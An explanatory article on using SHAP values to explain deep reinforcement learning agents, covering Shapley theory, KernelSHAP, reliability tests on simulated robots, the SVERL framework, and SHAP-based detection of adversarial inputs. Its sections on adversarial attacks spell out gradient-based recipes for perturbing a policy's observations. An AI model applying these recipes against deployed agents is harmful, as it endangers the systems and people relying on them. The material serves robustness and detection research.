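# SHAP values as explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents and as a means of detecting adversarial inputs

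## How Shapley values attribute an agent's action to its inputs

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. Researchers have used it to build systems that play Atari games and Go, control robots and fly simulated drones. They can inspect the network's weights but can't tell from them why it chose a particular action, such as turning a drone left. SHAP values are a common tool for this problem. They divide the credit for one output of a network among its inputs, giving each input a number. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists SHAP among the methods that researchers carried over to reinforcement learning from work on classifiers. Some researchers also train a separate model to recognise, from changes in the SHAP values, that someone has tampered with the network's inputs.

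### The agent and its policy

An agent is a trained system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its observation is everything it receives at one time step, and its policy is the function that maps the observation to an action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. During training, the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) expresses this goal as the expected sum of rewards over a whole run, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

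Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of this kind to fly a simulated quadcopter past obstacles to a goal about 20 metres away. The agent observes depth images from five time steps, in which each pixel gives the distance to a surface, along with the goal's bearing and distance. Its policy returns two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5, one for the forward speed and one for the yaw rate, which is how fast the drone turns about its vertical axis. Positive yaw values turn it right and negative values turn it left, and separate code multiplies the yaw output by 30 to get degrees per second. In training, the drone earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 2 for a crash, with smaller rewards for progress.

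Suppose this drone has a column in front of it and the goal a little to the left, and the policy returns a yaw output of 0.5, a right turn at 15 degrees per second. The turn takes the drone away from its goal, so the goal bearing alone cannot explain it. To simplify the arithmetic, this example leaves out the distance and uses two inputs, the goal bearing and the whole depth image, treated as a single input called "the obstacle". The figures below are invented.

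| Inputs known | Yaw output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| obstacle only | 0.6 |
| goal bearing only | −0.4 |
| both | 0.5 |

Simple subtraction gives no single answer for how much of the 0.5 belongs to each input. The obstacle raises the output by 0.6 when nothing else is known, but by 0.9 (from −0.4 to 0.5) when the bearing is known.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for cooperative games, in which any group of players, called a coalition, can secure some payout. The question is how to share the full group's payout fairly. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so Shapley's method gives each party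 a third of the credit for passing a bill.

The method lets the players join one at a time, notes how much the payout changes when a given player arrives, and averages that change over every order in which the players could have joined. As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. The payout of coalition S is v(S), so the last bracket is the player's marginal contribution, which is what S gains when i joins it. The fraction in front weights this contribution by the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. With three players, a given player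 arrives first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and after one particular player and before the other in a sixth.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned Shapley values into a general method for explaining models, which they named SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is its output.

With two inputs there are only two joining orders. If the obstacle comes first, the yaw output goes from 0 to 0.6 and then, when the bearing joins, down to 0.5. The obstacle contributes 0.6 and the bearing −0.1. If the bearing comes first, the output falls to −0.4 and then climbs to 0.5, so the bearing contributes −0.4 and the obstacle 0.9. Averaging gives

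- obstacle: (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75
- goal bearing: (−0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.25

and the two add up to 0.5, the output that needed explaining. In the drone's own units, the obstacle accounts for 22.5 degrees per second to the right and the goal for 7.5 to the left. The method has also dealt with the part of the output that neither input produces alone. The separate effects, 0.6 and −0.4, make only 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 appears only when the network has both inputs. The averaging hands half of that 0.3 to each.

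Four properties single this division out from all others.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payout of the full group minus the payout of the empty one. In the example, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: an input that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payout is the sum of two payouts, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games. The values for a policy that adds the outputs of two networks are therefore the sums of the values for each network.

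Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule with all four properties. The null player property is needed, although Beechey and colleagues treat it as a consequence of the other three. Splitting the total equally among the inputs, which gives the obstacle and the bearing 0.25 each, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity but violates the null player property, because it gives credit even to inputs that do nothing. Lundberg and Lee reach the same values from a different list of properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

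### Filling in for absent inputs

All of this assumes that the figures in the table exist, but only the last row comes directly from the network. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and needs a number for each, so the policy has no defined output for an observation with missing values.

One remedy is to train a separate network for every subset of inputs. Hickling and colleagues give a formula of this form, with one model trained with the input and another without it, although the approximation they use needs no retraining. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs would require more than a million networks. Beechey and colleagues point out a further difficulty for agents. Training may fail to converge when the agent lacks part of the observation, and even if it succeeds, the new agent has solved a different problem, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what the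 original agent would do with less information.

Another remedy is a fixed placeholder such as zero, but the network processes it as an ordinary reading. In the drone's depth images, zero encodes a distance of 0 metres, so setting the whole image to zero would represent a surface directly against the drone.

The usual method fills the gap from background data, a stored set of earlier observations. To find the output "with only the obstacle known", it combines the present depth image with the goal bearing from each stored observation in turn, runs the network on each combination, and averages the outputs. If the background data hold four observations, with the goal far to the left, slightly left, slightly right and far to the right, and the network returns 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for these bearings, the average is 0.6, the figure in the table. The row for the bearing is calculated the same way,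 with the bearing fixed and the depth images taken from the stored observations. For "neither", the network runs on the stored observations unchanged, and the average of its outputs is the base value from which all the attributions start.

SHAP values therefore explain a difference from an average, and that average depends on the stored observations. If only the two observations with the goal on the right had been stored, the same depth image would have scored 0.85 instead of 0.6. The uniqueness proof does not remove this dependence because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, it holds only after the value of a coalition has been defined, and that definition also affects the attributions. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether the borrowed values should at least be compatible with the known ones, so that the network never receives an impossible combination.

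Using background data avoids retraining but does not reduce the number of coalitions. With 20 inputs and 100 stored observations, explaining one action exactly would take about 105 million runs of the network, so in practice researchers approximate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) covers the two most important approximations for agents: KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, and DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer.

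An agent with several outputs has a separate set of Shapley values for each. The drone has one set for forward speed and one for yaw rate, and an input may matter a great deal to one output and hardly at all to the other. Hickling and colleagues study only the yaw values because the forward speed stays at its maximum throughout a flight. They plotted the sum of the yaw values alongside the actual yaw output over one run of the course. The two curves nearly coincide apart from a small constant gap, which they interpret as a slight built-in tendency to turn left. The efficiency property implies that this gap is the base value, which is the average output over the background data. The base value was 0 in the worked example but need not be.

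When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the output to explain is usually the probability of an action or the network's score for it. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows a direction and a distance, and either item alone is enough to make the car turn right. Without either, the car would turn left or right at random. Each item therefore has a Shapley value of 0.25 for the probability of turning right, which rises from 0.5 to 1, and −0.25 for the probability of turning left.

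### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an observation that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make the network give a wrong output. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced the weakness to the large number of input values. If a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every shift pushes the total the same way. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the total moves by about 0.39. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about a hundredth as much. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same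 method to work.

Their recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

In this formula, x is the original input, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the directions for all pixels. With an ε of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it made a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassify 99.9% of its test images.

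The attack strength ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Researchers usually state it in multiples of 1/255, because ordinary digital images store each colour value in 8 bits and cannot record smaller changes.

A photograph of a cat has a correct label y, but no one has marked the correct move for each frame of a game. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the action that the policy itself rates highest as y. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, points out that this assumes the attacked policy is already optimal, so that any push away from its preferred action does harm. The assumption is reasonable for a well-trained agent but doubtful for a poor one. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games, and in many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the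 score by half or more. That ε is about a quarter of one 8-bit step, so saving the frames as ordinary image files would round the change away. An attacker at that strength has to change the network's input after any such rounding.

The drone needs a different label because its output is a number on a continuous scale. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and y, and y is the agent's own current output, the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero at every pixel. The attacker has to choose another value for y, so the procedure of Hickling and colleagues starts by setting a target action.

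A single step relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore replaced it with many small steps, which they called the basic iterative method. Each round computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small amount α along the gradient's sign, and then clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value. They set α to 1/255 and ran 20 rounds for an ε of 16/255. On 50,000 photographs, the single-step attack halved an image classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, 2/255. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than the single step when ε was below 48/255. Above that, it stopped improving, while the single step kept distorting the image until even people could not recognise it.

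Clipping matters when comparing published attack strengths. Hickling and colleagues describe the method without clipping, as the fast gradient sign method applied repeatedly with the full ε each time. Taken literally, 20 rounds at 1/255 can change a pixel by as much as 20/255, so the stated ε limits each step rather than the total change.

All these calculations need the gradient of the network under attack, and so its weights, which makes the attack white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can train a substitute agent on the same task, compute the changes against the substitute, and hope that they also work on the target. Huang and colleagues found that they often do. The effect was weaker the less the attacker knew about the target, but scores still fell substantially on most games.

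Because SHAP values satisfy efficiency, if the background data and therefore the base value stay the same, any change in the output changes the sum of the SHAP values by the same amount. An attack that changes the drone's yaw output from 0.5 to −0.5 must lower that sum by exactly 1, spread in some way across the inputs. An attack that leaves the output unchanged need not change any SHAP values, though it may.

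### Measuring a detector

A detector is a separate model that labels each observation as normal or manipulated. It usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a label. Its accuracy is the share of all observations that it labels correctly. Its detection rate is the share of manipulated observations that it labels correctly, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal observations that it labels as manipulated.

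Accuracy alone doesn't determine a detector's false alarm rate or missed attack rate. Hickling and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 normal and 1,000 manipulated observations. On such a test, a detector with 80% accuracy makes 400 mistakes. These could all be missed attacks, with no false alarms, or all false alarms, at a rate of 40%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, so a single accuracy figure describes the detector at only one threshold.

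Because the test set is split evenly between normal and manipulated observations, its results also overstate how reliable the detector's alarms would be in use, when most observations will be normal. A detector that catches 90% of manipulated observations and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal ones has an accuracy of 90% on any mix. But if one observation in a thousand is manipulated, it correctly flags 90 out of 100,000 observations and wrongly flags 9,990, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In the drone procedure an alarm stops the drone, so at that rate nearly every stop would be unnecessary.

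## Simulated robots: testing SHAP values on agents with few sensors

Researchers first applied SHAP values to agents that receive only a few numbers at each step, such as sensor readings. In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained an agent on real traffic data to choose among 11 phases of the lights at a roundabout, and used SHAP to connect each choice to the road detectors. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that detectors on busy approaches received large values and those on quiet approaches small ones, so engineers could see that the agent was responding to the traffic. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) explained an agent that controls a car's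 speed by showing users which inputs pushed it to accelerate or brake at each point of the route. Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied DeepSHAP to an agent that handles emergencies in a simulated power grid. The values made it clearer which variables contributed to changes in the grid, but they were hard to understand until the researchers converted them into probabilities.

The car's agent has seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. Its output runs from −1 for the hardest braking to 1 for full acceleration. At 270 metres into a test route, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second where the limit was 33.3, and the agent accelerated fully. SHAP values divide this output of 1 into a base value of 0.08 and contributions of 1.45 from the current limit, −0.78 from the car's speed, 0.09 from the previous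 acceleration and 0.16 from the other four inputs combined.

Liessner and colleagues then plotted every input along the route and coloured each curve by its SHAP value, red for a push towards acceleration and blue for a push towards braking. The curve for the distance to a lower speed limit ahead turned blue as the car approached it. The curve for the limit after that stayed almost grey, meaning its SHAP values were close to zero. The previous acceleration tended to push the output the same way again, which fits a reward that penalised jerky driving. The researchers judged the SHAP values by whether they made sense to someone who knows about driving, and suggested that a car speeding up because it was already going fast would be a strong sign of a fault.

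Agreement with expert knowledge is a weak test of SHAP values, because a wrong attribution can also look sensible. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran numerical tests instead in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. Using KernelSHAP, they measured how much SHAP values depend on the background data, and whether the inputs with the largest values are the ones the agent most needs.

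### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP works on any model because it only needs to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs. For one observation with J inputs and one policy output, it takes four steps.

1. Choose coalitions. Each coalition is a list z of J zeros and ones, with 1 for a known input and 0 for an absent one. A robot with eight inputs has 256 coalitions, few enough to use them all. A robot with 27 inputs has about 134 million, so the method uses a random sample.
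2. Fill the gaps from the background data, and take the average of the policy's outputs as the payout of the coalition.
3. Fit a linear model to these payouts, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φⱼzⱼ, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.
4. Read off the coefficients. The SHAP value of each input is the coefficient of its zero-or-one variable, and φ₀ is the base value.

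The weights in the third step turn an ordinary regression into an estimate of Shapley values. An older method, LIME, also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, but chooses its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if a coalition with |z| known inputs gets the weight

π(z) = (J − 1) / ( C(J, |z|) · |z| · (J − |z|) )

where C(J, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With eight inputs, a coalition of one known input or of seven has a weight of 1/8, and a coalition of four has a weight of 1/160. The small coalitions show what an input does almost alone, and the large ones show what changes when it is missing. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The linear model must therefore match these two payouts exactly, which gives the efficiency property. In practice,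 software imposes the two matches as constraints and leaves the infinite weights out.

The drone example from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. The payout is 0 with neither input known and 0.5 with both, so φ₀ is 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.5. The payout is 0.6 with only the obstacle known and −0.4 with only the goal bearing known, and these add up to only 0.2. No pair of coefficients can fit all four payouts, so least squares splits the missing 0.3 equally between the two inputs. This gives 0.75 for the obstacle and −0.25 for the bearing, the same as the average over joining orders.

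The regression uses every payout to estimate all the coefficients at once. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs to reach similar accuracy than estimating each input's value separately. Explaining a single observation with 2,000 coalitions and 1,000 stored observations still takes two million runs of the policy, or 10,000 with five stored observations.

The second step also assumes that the inputs are independent, since it fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones. But a robot's joint angles and speeds are correlated. A review by Hickling and colleagues describes a robot arm that Remman and colleagues trained to push a lever. The SHAP values for the arm's joints were less prominent than Remman's team had expected, and they suspected that correlation between the inputs was the cause. They later changed KernelSHAP's sampling to also count the effect an input has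 through other inputs.

### How much background data the values need

Engelhardt and colleagues used six standard control tasks. In one, the agent fires a spacecraft's main and side engines to land on a marked area of the Moon. In the other five, it applies torque to a simulated robot's joints to move the robot forward as fast as possible. The robots are a jointed swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a flat "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. The ant has 27 inputs and 8 outputs, so explaining one observation produces 216 SHAP values.

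For each task they let the trained agent play ten episodes (complete runs of the task) and stored the observations, about 1,700 for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to N observations, with N from 1 to 1,000, either by drawing at random or by clustering, which sorts the observations into N groups and keeps the centre of each. With these as the background, they computed SHAP values for 1,000 observations from other episodes and compared them with the values from a background of 1,000. They first divided the values for each output by that output's standard deviation, so that outputs with a wide range would not dominate the comparison.

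The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/Nᵏ. The table gives the exponent k that they fitted for each task.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs | k, random draw | k, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

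For random draws, k is close to 0.5, as the law of large numbers predicts. The error falls with the square root of N, the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as much data. Clustering gave smaller errors, and Engelhardt and colleagues recommend it because it adds only seconds to a computation that can take hours. But its advantage in k shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and disappears for the ant. There, clustering still roughly halves the error at any given N, but the error falls no faster as N grows than it does with random draws. A few cluster centres probably represent a space of 27 dimensions less well than one of eight.

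Five stored observations were enough by their standard, which was that the error should be well below the spread of the SHAP values. With five cluster centres, the fitted curves give errors between about 0.05 for the swimmer and 0.14 for the lander, in units of the output's standard deviation. Errors of this size are small enough to separate inputs with a large effect from inputs with almost none, but a user who needs the exact order of several inputs with similar effects would want a smaller error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found, on one dataset outside reinforcement learning, that rankings became more consistent as the background grew. It recommends using as large a background as possible.

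The comparison also misses any error that a larger background does not fix. The reference values come from KernelSHAP too, so they rely on the same assumption that inputs are independent. Because KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random, two runs on the same observation with the same background can also give different values. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) tested this on models for tabular data by explaining each chosen case 20 times, and proposed a different way of choosing coalitions to make the results more stable. This random variation matters when training a detector on SHAP values, since it changes them even when nobody has altered the observation.

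Small background sets save time, but the computation is still slow. For the two tasks with eight inputs, explaining 1,000 observations took minutes of processor time. For the walker, the half-cheetah and the ant, it took roughly one to six hours, or about 4 to 20 seconds per observation, depending on the robot and the size of the background. That is fast enough for studying a recorded run but too slow for checking a robot while it moves. Løver and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021 with an agent that docks a ship. According to the review by Hickling and colleagues, Løver's team preferred to get real-time explanations from a simpler model that imitated the agent, but rated SHAP above LIME for analysis afterwards.

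Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to predict the SHAP values of any observation. They train it on the same weighted least-squares problem that KernelSHAP solves, then correct its predictions so that they add up to the right total. KernelSHAP has to start sampling again for every observation and whenever the policy changes. Training the second network shares the sampling across all observations and can continue as the agent learns.

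### Importance and the loss of return

A SHAP value concerns one output at one moment. To get a single importance for each input, Engelhardt and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values over 1,000 observations, divided by the standard deviation of the output, and then averaged over all outputs:

Iⱼ = (1/A) · Σₐ ( mean |φⱼ,ₐ| / σₐ )

Here A is the number of outputs, φⱼ,ₐ is the SHAP value of input j for output a, and σₐ is the standard deviation of output a. Averaging over the outputs hides some differences between them. For example, the sideways speed of the swimmer's tip has a large effect on one of the swimmer's two motors and little effect on the other.

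They then tested whether the agent does badly without the inputs that score highest. They "blinded" the agent to one input at a time by replacing it with its average value throughout, let the agent play 100 episodes, and recorded the return, which is the total reward per episode. If SHAP importance matches importance for the task, blinding the agent to the inputs with the highest Iⱼ should give the lowest returns, and the correlation between Iⱼ and return should be close to −1.

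| Task | Return with all inputs | Correlation r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 354 | −0.909 | 0.83 |
| Lunar lander | 279 | −0.829 | 0.69 |
| Walker | 4,470 | −0.687 | 0.47 |
| Ant | 5,967 | −0.557 | 0.31 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,098 | −0.530 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 3,660 | −0.036 | 0.001 |

The squared correlation r² is the share of the variation in returns that a linear fit to the importances explains. It is high for the two tasks with eight inputs, but each correlation is based on only eight points, one per input. For the half-cheetah and the ant it is under a third, and many inputs with lower importance account for a larger loss of return than inputs with higher importance. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a valuable tool for agents with several outputs, but that users should interpret the importances with caution. The results for the larger robots support the second conclusion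 more strongly than the first.

The correlation fails completely for the hopper because blinding it to any one of its 11 inputs reduces its return by almost the same amount, which leaves the differences in importance with nothing to correlate with. Videos of the worst episodes, for the hopper and the other robots, show the robot falling over or the environment ending the episode early because a reading has left the permitted range. A fall is irreversible, so an input that shifts the torque only slightly can still determine whether the robot stays up. SHAP values measure the size of the shift but not its later effects. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that this is why the swimmer, which can't fall, behaves so differently from the hopper, but they leave the cause open and mention interactions between inputs as another possibility.

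The collapse does not mean that the task needs all 11 inputs. Engelhardt and colleagues trained new hoppers from scratch, each without one of the inputs. None matched the original, but most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 with all the inputs. The exceptions lacked the angle of the thigh, the angle of the torso or the angular speed of the foot. So for most inputs, the original agent had come to depend on information that a new agent could largely do without. SHAP values describe the particular agent being explained, and in a case like this they cannot identify which sensors an engineer could leave off the next robot.

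Averages hide other failures too. Without the angle of its tip as an input, the swimmer does very well in some episodes and very badly in others. To swim, it has to turn its rear joint to the opposite side from the tip. It still receives the tip's angular speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it doesn't show which side the tip is on. When the agent turns the rear joint the right way it swims well, and otherwise it comes to a standstill. Removing several inputs together often causes a complete breakdown, even when removing each one alone reduces return only slightly. A user therefore can't add up the individual losses or decide which inputs are unnecessary by testing them one at a time.

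Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study by Engelhardt and colleagues. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, used three of the same robots, but they applied SHAP to the training algorithm and its settings, to explain how much return an agent loses when it moves from one physics simulator to another. Their study therefore doesn't test whether an input's SHAP importance matches its worth to the agent. Industrial users still rely on averaged SHAP values. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes an agent that runs a factory's compressed-air supply. The paper averages SHAP values over many observations to find which inputs, such as pressure or forecast demand, consistently matter. It also plots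 SHAP values against the raw readings to check that the agent has learned physically plausible responses, and breaks down single decisions in unusual situations. The hopper result bears mainly on the averages, because an input with a small average may still be the one that prevents a failure.

### Jumps in SHAP values over time

Each time step has its own SHAP values, so a user can plot them over an episode, as Liessner and colleagues did for the car. Engelhardt and colleagues warn that such plots are easy to misread. Over about 70 steps of the swimmer's motion, the SHAP value for the sideways speed of its tip starts strongly positive, drops steeply to strongly negative around step 10, and climbs back around step 25. A reader could easily mistake this for an input that first helped the motor and then began to work against it.

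In fact the motor's torque had jumped. The swimmer moves by driving the motor one way and then the other, so the motor's output switches between positive and negative. Because of the efficiency property, when the output changes sign, the SHAP values of the inputs that account for most of it must change sign too. Suppose the base value is 0 and the tip's speed contributes 0.7 to an output of 1, then −0.7 to an output of −1. It accounts for 70% of the output both times, so its importance has not changed. The sign gives the direction of the torque and doesn't indicate how useful the input is.

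A detector that treated every sudden jump as a sign of tampering would raise a false alarm on each stroke of the swimmer. To be useful, it has to distinguish jumps caused by manipulated observations from those in normal behaviour, which requires examples of both.

SHAP values can be close to zero because an agent's output never changes. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) computed SHAP values for three agents playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, after compressing the images into 16 numbers. One agent took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, and all of its SHAP values were close to zero. Its output always equalled its average output, so there was no difference to divide among the inputs. These values therefore don't show which parts of the image a good player would need.

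Each SHAP value explains a single step, so plotting the values over time does not explain a sequence of actions. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) examines this limit at a simulated road junction, where a human operator decides whether to follow the agent's choice of traffic signal. Its method explains a recommendation by looking ahead to later steps. In a test with disrupted traffic, it revealed warning signs that did not appear in the SHAP values for the current step. The scenario was designed to expose this limit, so it gives little idea of how often an operator would encounter it on an ordinary day.

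## Grid worlds and Mastermind: what a Shapley value of an agent explains

In the hopper experiment, the SHAP values explained the torque at each joint, while the blinding test measured the return. An input can affect one without affecting the other. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier studies had applied Shapley values to agents without working out what the results meant. In the extended version of 2025, Beechey and colleagues used their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), to separate three quantities: the action the agent chooses, the return it can expect, and a prediction of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. They used grid worlds and puzzles, most of them small enough for exact calculation. The agent observes the whole state of these games, so "state" and "observation"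 mean the same thing here.

### A payout for each quantity

Shapley's formula needs a payout v(C) for every coalition C of known inputs. SVERL defines a different one for each quantity, where s is the state to explain:

- Action: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(s′, a)
- Return: v(C) = the expected total reward from s onwards, if the agent acts on C alone whenever it is in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else
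- Prediction: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · V̂(s′)

s_C is the values of the known inputs, π(s′, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s′, and V̂(s′) is the predicted return from s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the agent's time in s′, counting only time in states that match s on the known inputs. The action payout is therefore an average over the matching states that the agent actually visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies restricted to the known inputs, this average is closest to the original policy in mean squared error. If the output is a number, such as a torque, the agent's mean output replaces the probability.

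To "act on C alone", the agent uses those averaged probabilities, so hiding an input affects the return only by changing what the agent does in s. In the prediction payout, the agent's behaviour does not change, and hiding an input only means the forecast uses less information.

The car that follows road signs shows the difference. It passes two junctions, where the signs read "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving. Both turns at the first junction lead to the goal by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the run. The car scores the same whether it is given the direction, the distance or both, so the two inputs always share the credit equally.

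| Junction | Quantity | Neither input known | One or both known | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | expected return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | expected return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second | predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

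At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return. The sign lowers the prediction because it shows that the car still has a long way to go. At the second junction, the sign has the same effect on the action but is worth 5 points of return.

Knowing an input can also reduce the return. In a grid world two squares wide, an agent starts in either bottom square and has to reach the top. From the bottom-left square it must go right and then up three times, because the square above is missing. From the bottom-right square it goes up three times. It loses a point each time it bumps into a wall. When the agent is at the bottom right and knows neither coordinate, it goes up with probability 6/7, the share of its normal moves that go up, and its expected return is 6.83. Knowing only the column raises the expected return to 7, as does knowing both coordinates.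 Knowing only the row lowers it to 6.5, because the agent might be at the bottom left, so it now tries to go right a third of the time. The Shapley value of the column is (0.17 + 0.5)/2 = 0.33, and that of the row is (−0.33 + 0)/2 = −0.17.

### The case against earlier uses

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues call earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". Some researchers, including Zhang's team with its power-grid agent, had applied them to the value function, the part of an agent that predicts its return. Beechey and colleagues object that the resulting Shapley values need not reflect how the agent acts or how well it performs.

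Their example is a grid of four squares, two by two, with the goal above the top row. The agent starts in either bottom square and its best move is always up, at the same cost of 1 point per move and 10 points for arriving. Its predicted return is 8 from each bottom square and 9 from each top square. It visits all four equally often. For the bottom-left square, the prediction payouts are

- neither coordinate known: (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5
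- row known: (8 + 8)/2 = 8
- column known: (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5
- both known: 8

Learning the row lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not the column is known, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5 and the column has 0. If the payout is the agent's actual return instead, both coordinates get 0, because the agent goes up whichever coordinates it knows and its return from this square is always 8.

The opposite mismatch occurs in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. When the opponent has two in a row, the agent has to block, and the return payout gives those two squares the largest values. The prediction payout gives every square zero, because an agent that plays well always draws, so no square helps predict the result.

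"Incorrect" describes the interpretation better than the arithmetic. The −0.5 describes the forecast correctly, since starting from the bottom row does mean half a point less than average. It becomes an error only when a reader takes it as a reason for moving up or as a measure of how much the agent needs the row. The 2025 version therefore classes the earlier studies of value functions as explanations of predictions.

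Studies of the policy, such as those of the traffic lights and the car's speed, do explain actions. They can be criticised as incomplete, because an input with a large value for an action may make no difference to the return, like the sign at the first junction. Some also risk an error by using the action's number as the payout. If 1 means left, 2 means brake and 3 means right, averaging left and right gives "brake". The payout should instead be the probability of an action. Qian and colleagues had the same problem when they imitated Atari agents with simple models. A linear formula that returned an action number scored close to zero on *Road Runner*, which has 18 actions, whereas decision trees kept about 99% or more of the score of the two agents that used more than one action.

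Shapley values can cancel out when averaged over a whole run. Beechey and colleagues prove that under SVERL's payouts for actions and predictions, each input's average value is exactly zero if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, because the values measure departures from an average. Researchers can avoid this by averaging absolute values, as Engelhardt's team did for the robots. Shapley values for the return need not cancel. The 2023 paper also defines a version of the return payout that hides inputs in every state, which is closer to the blinding test than the single-state version. In the grid world with the missing square, it gives the column 1.43 and the row 0.64.

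### Matching states or independent replacement

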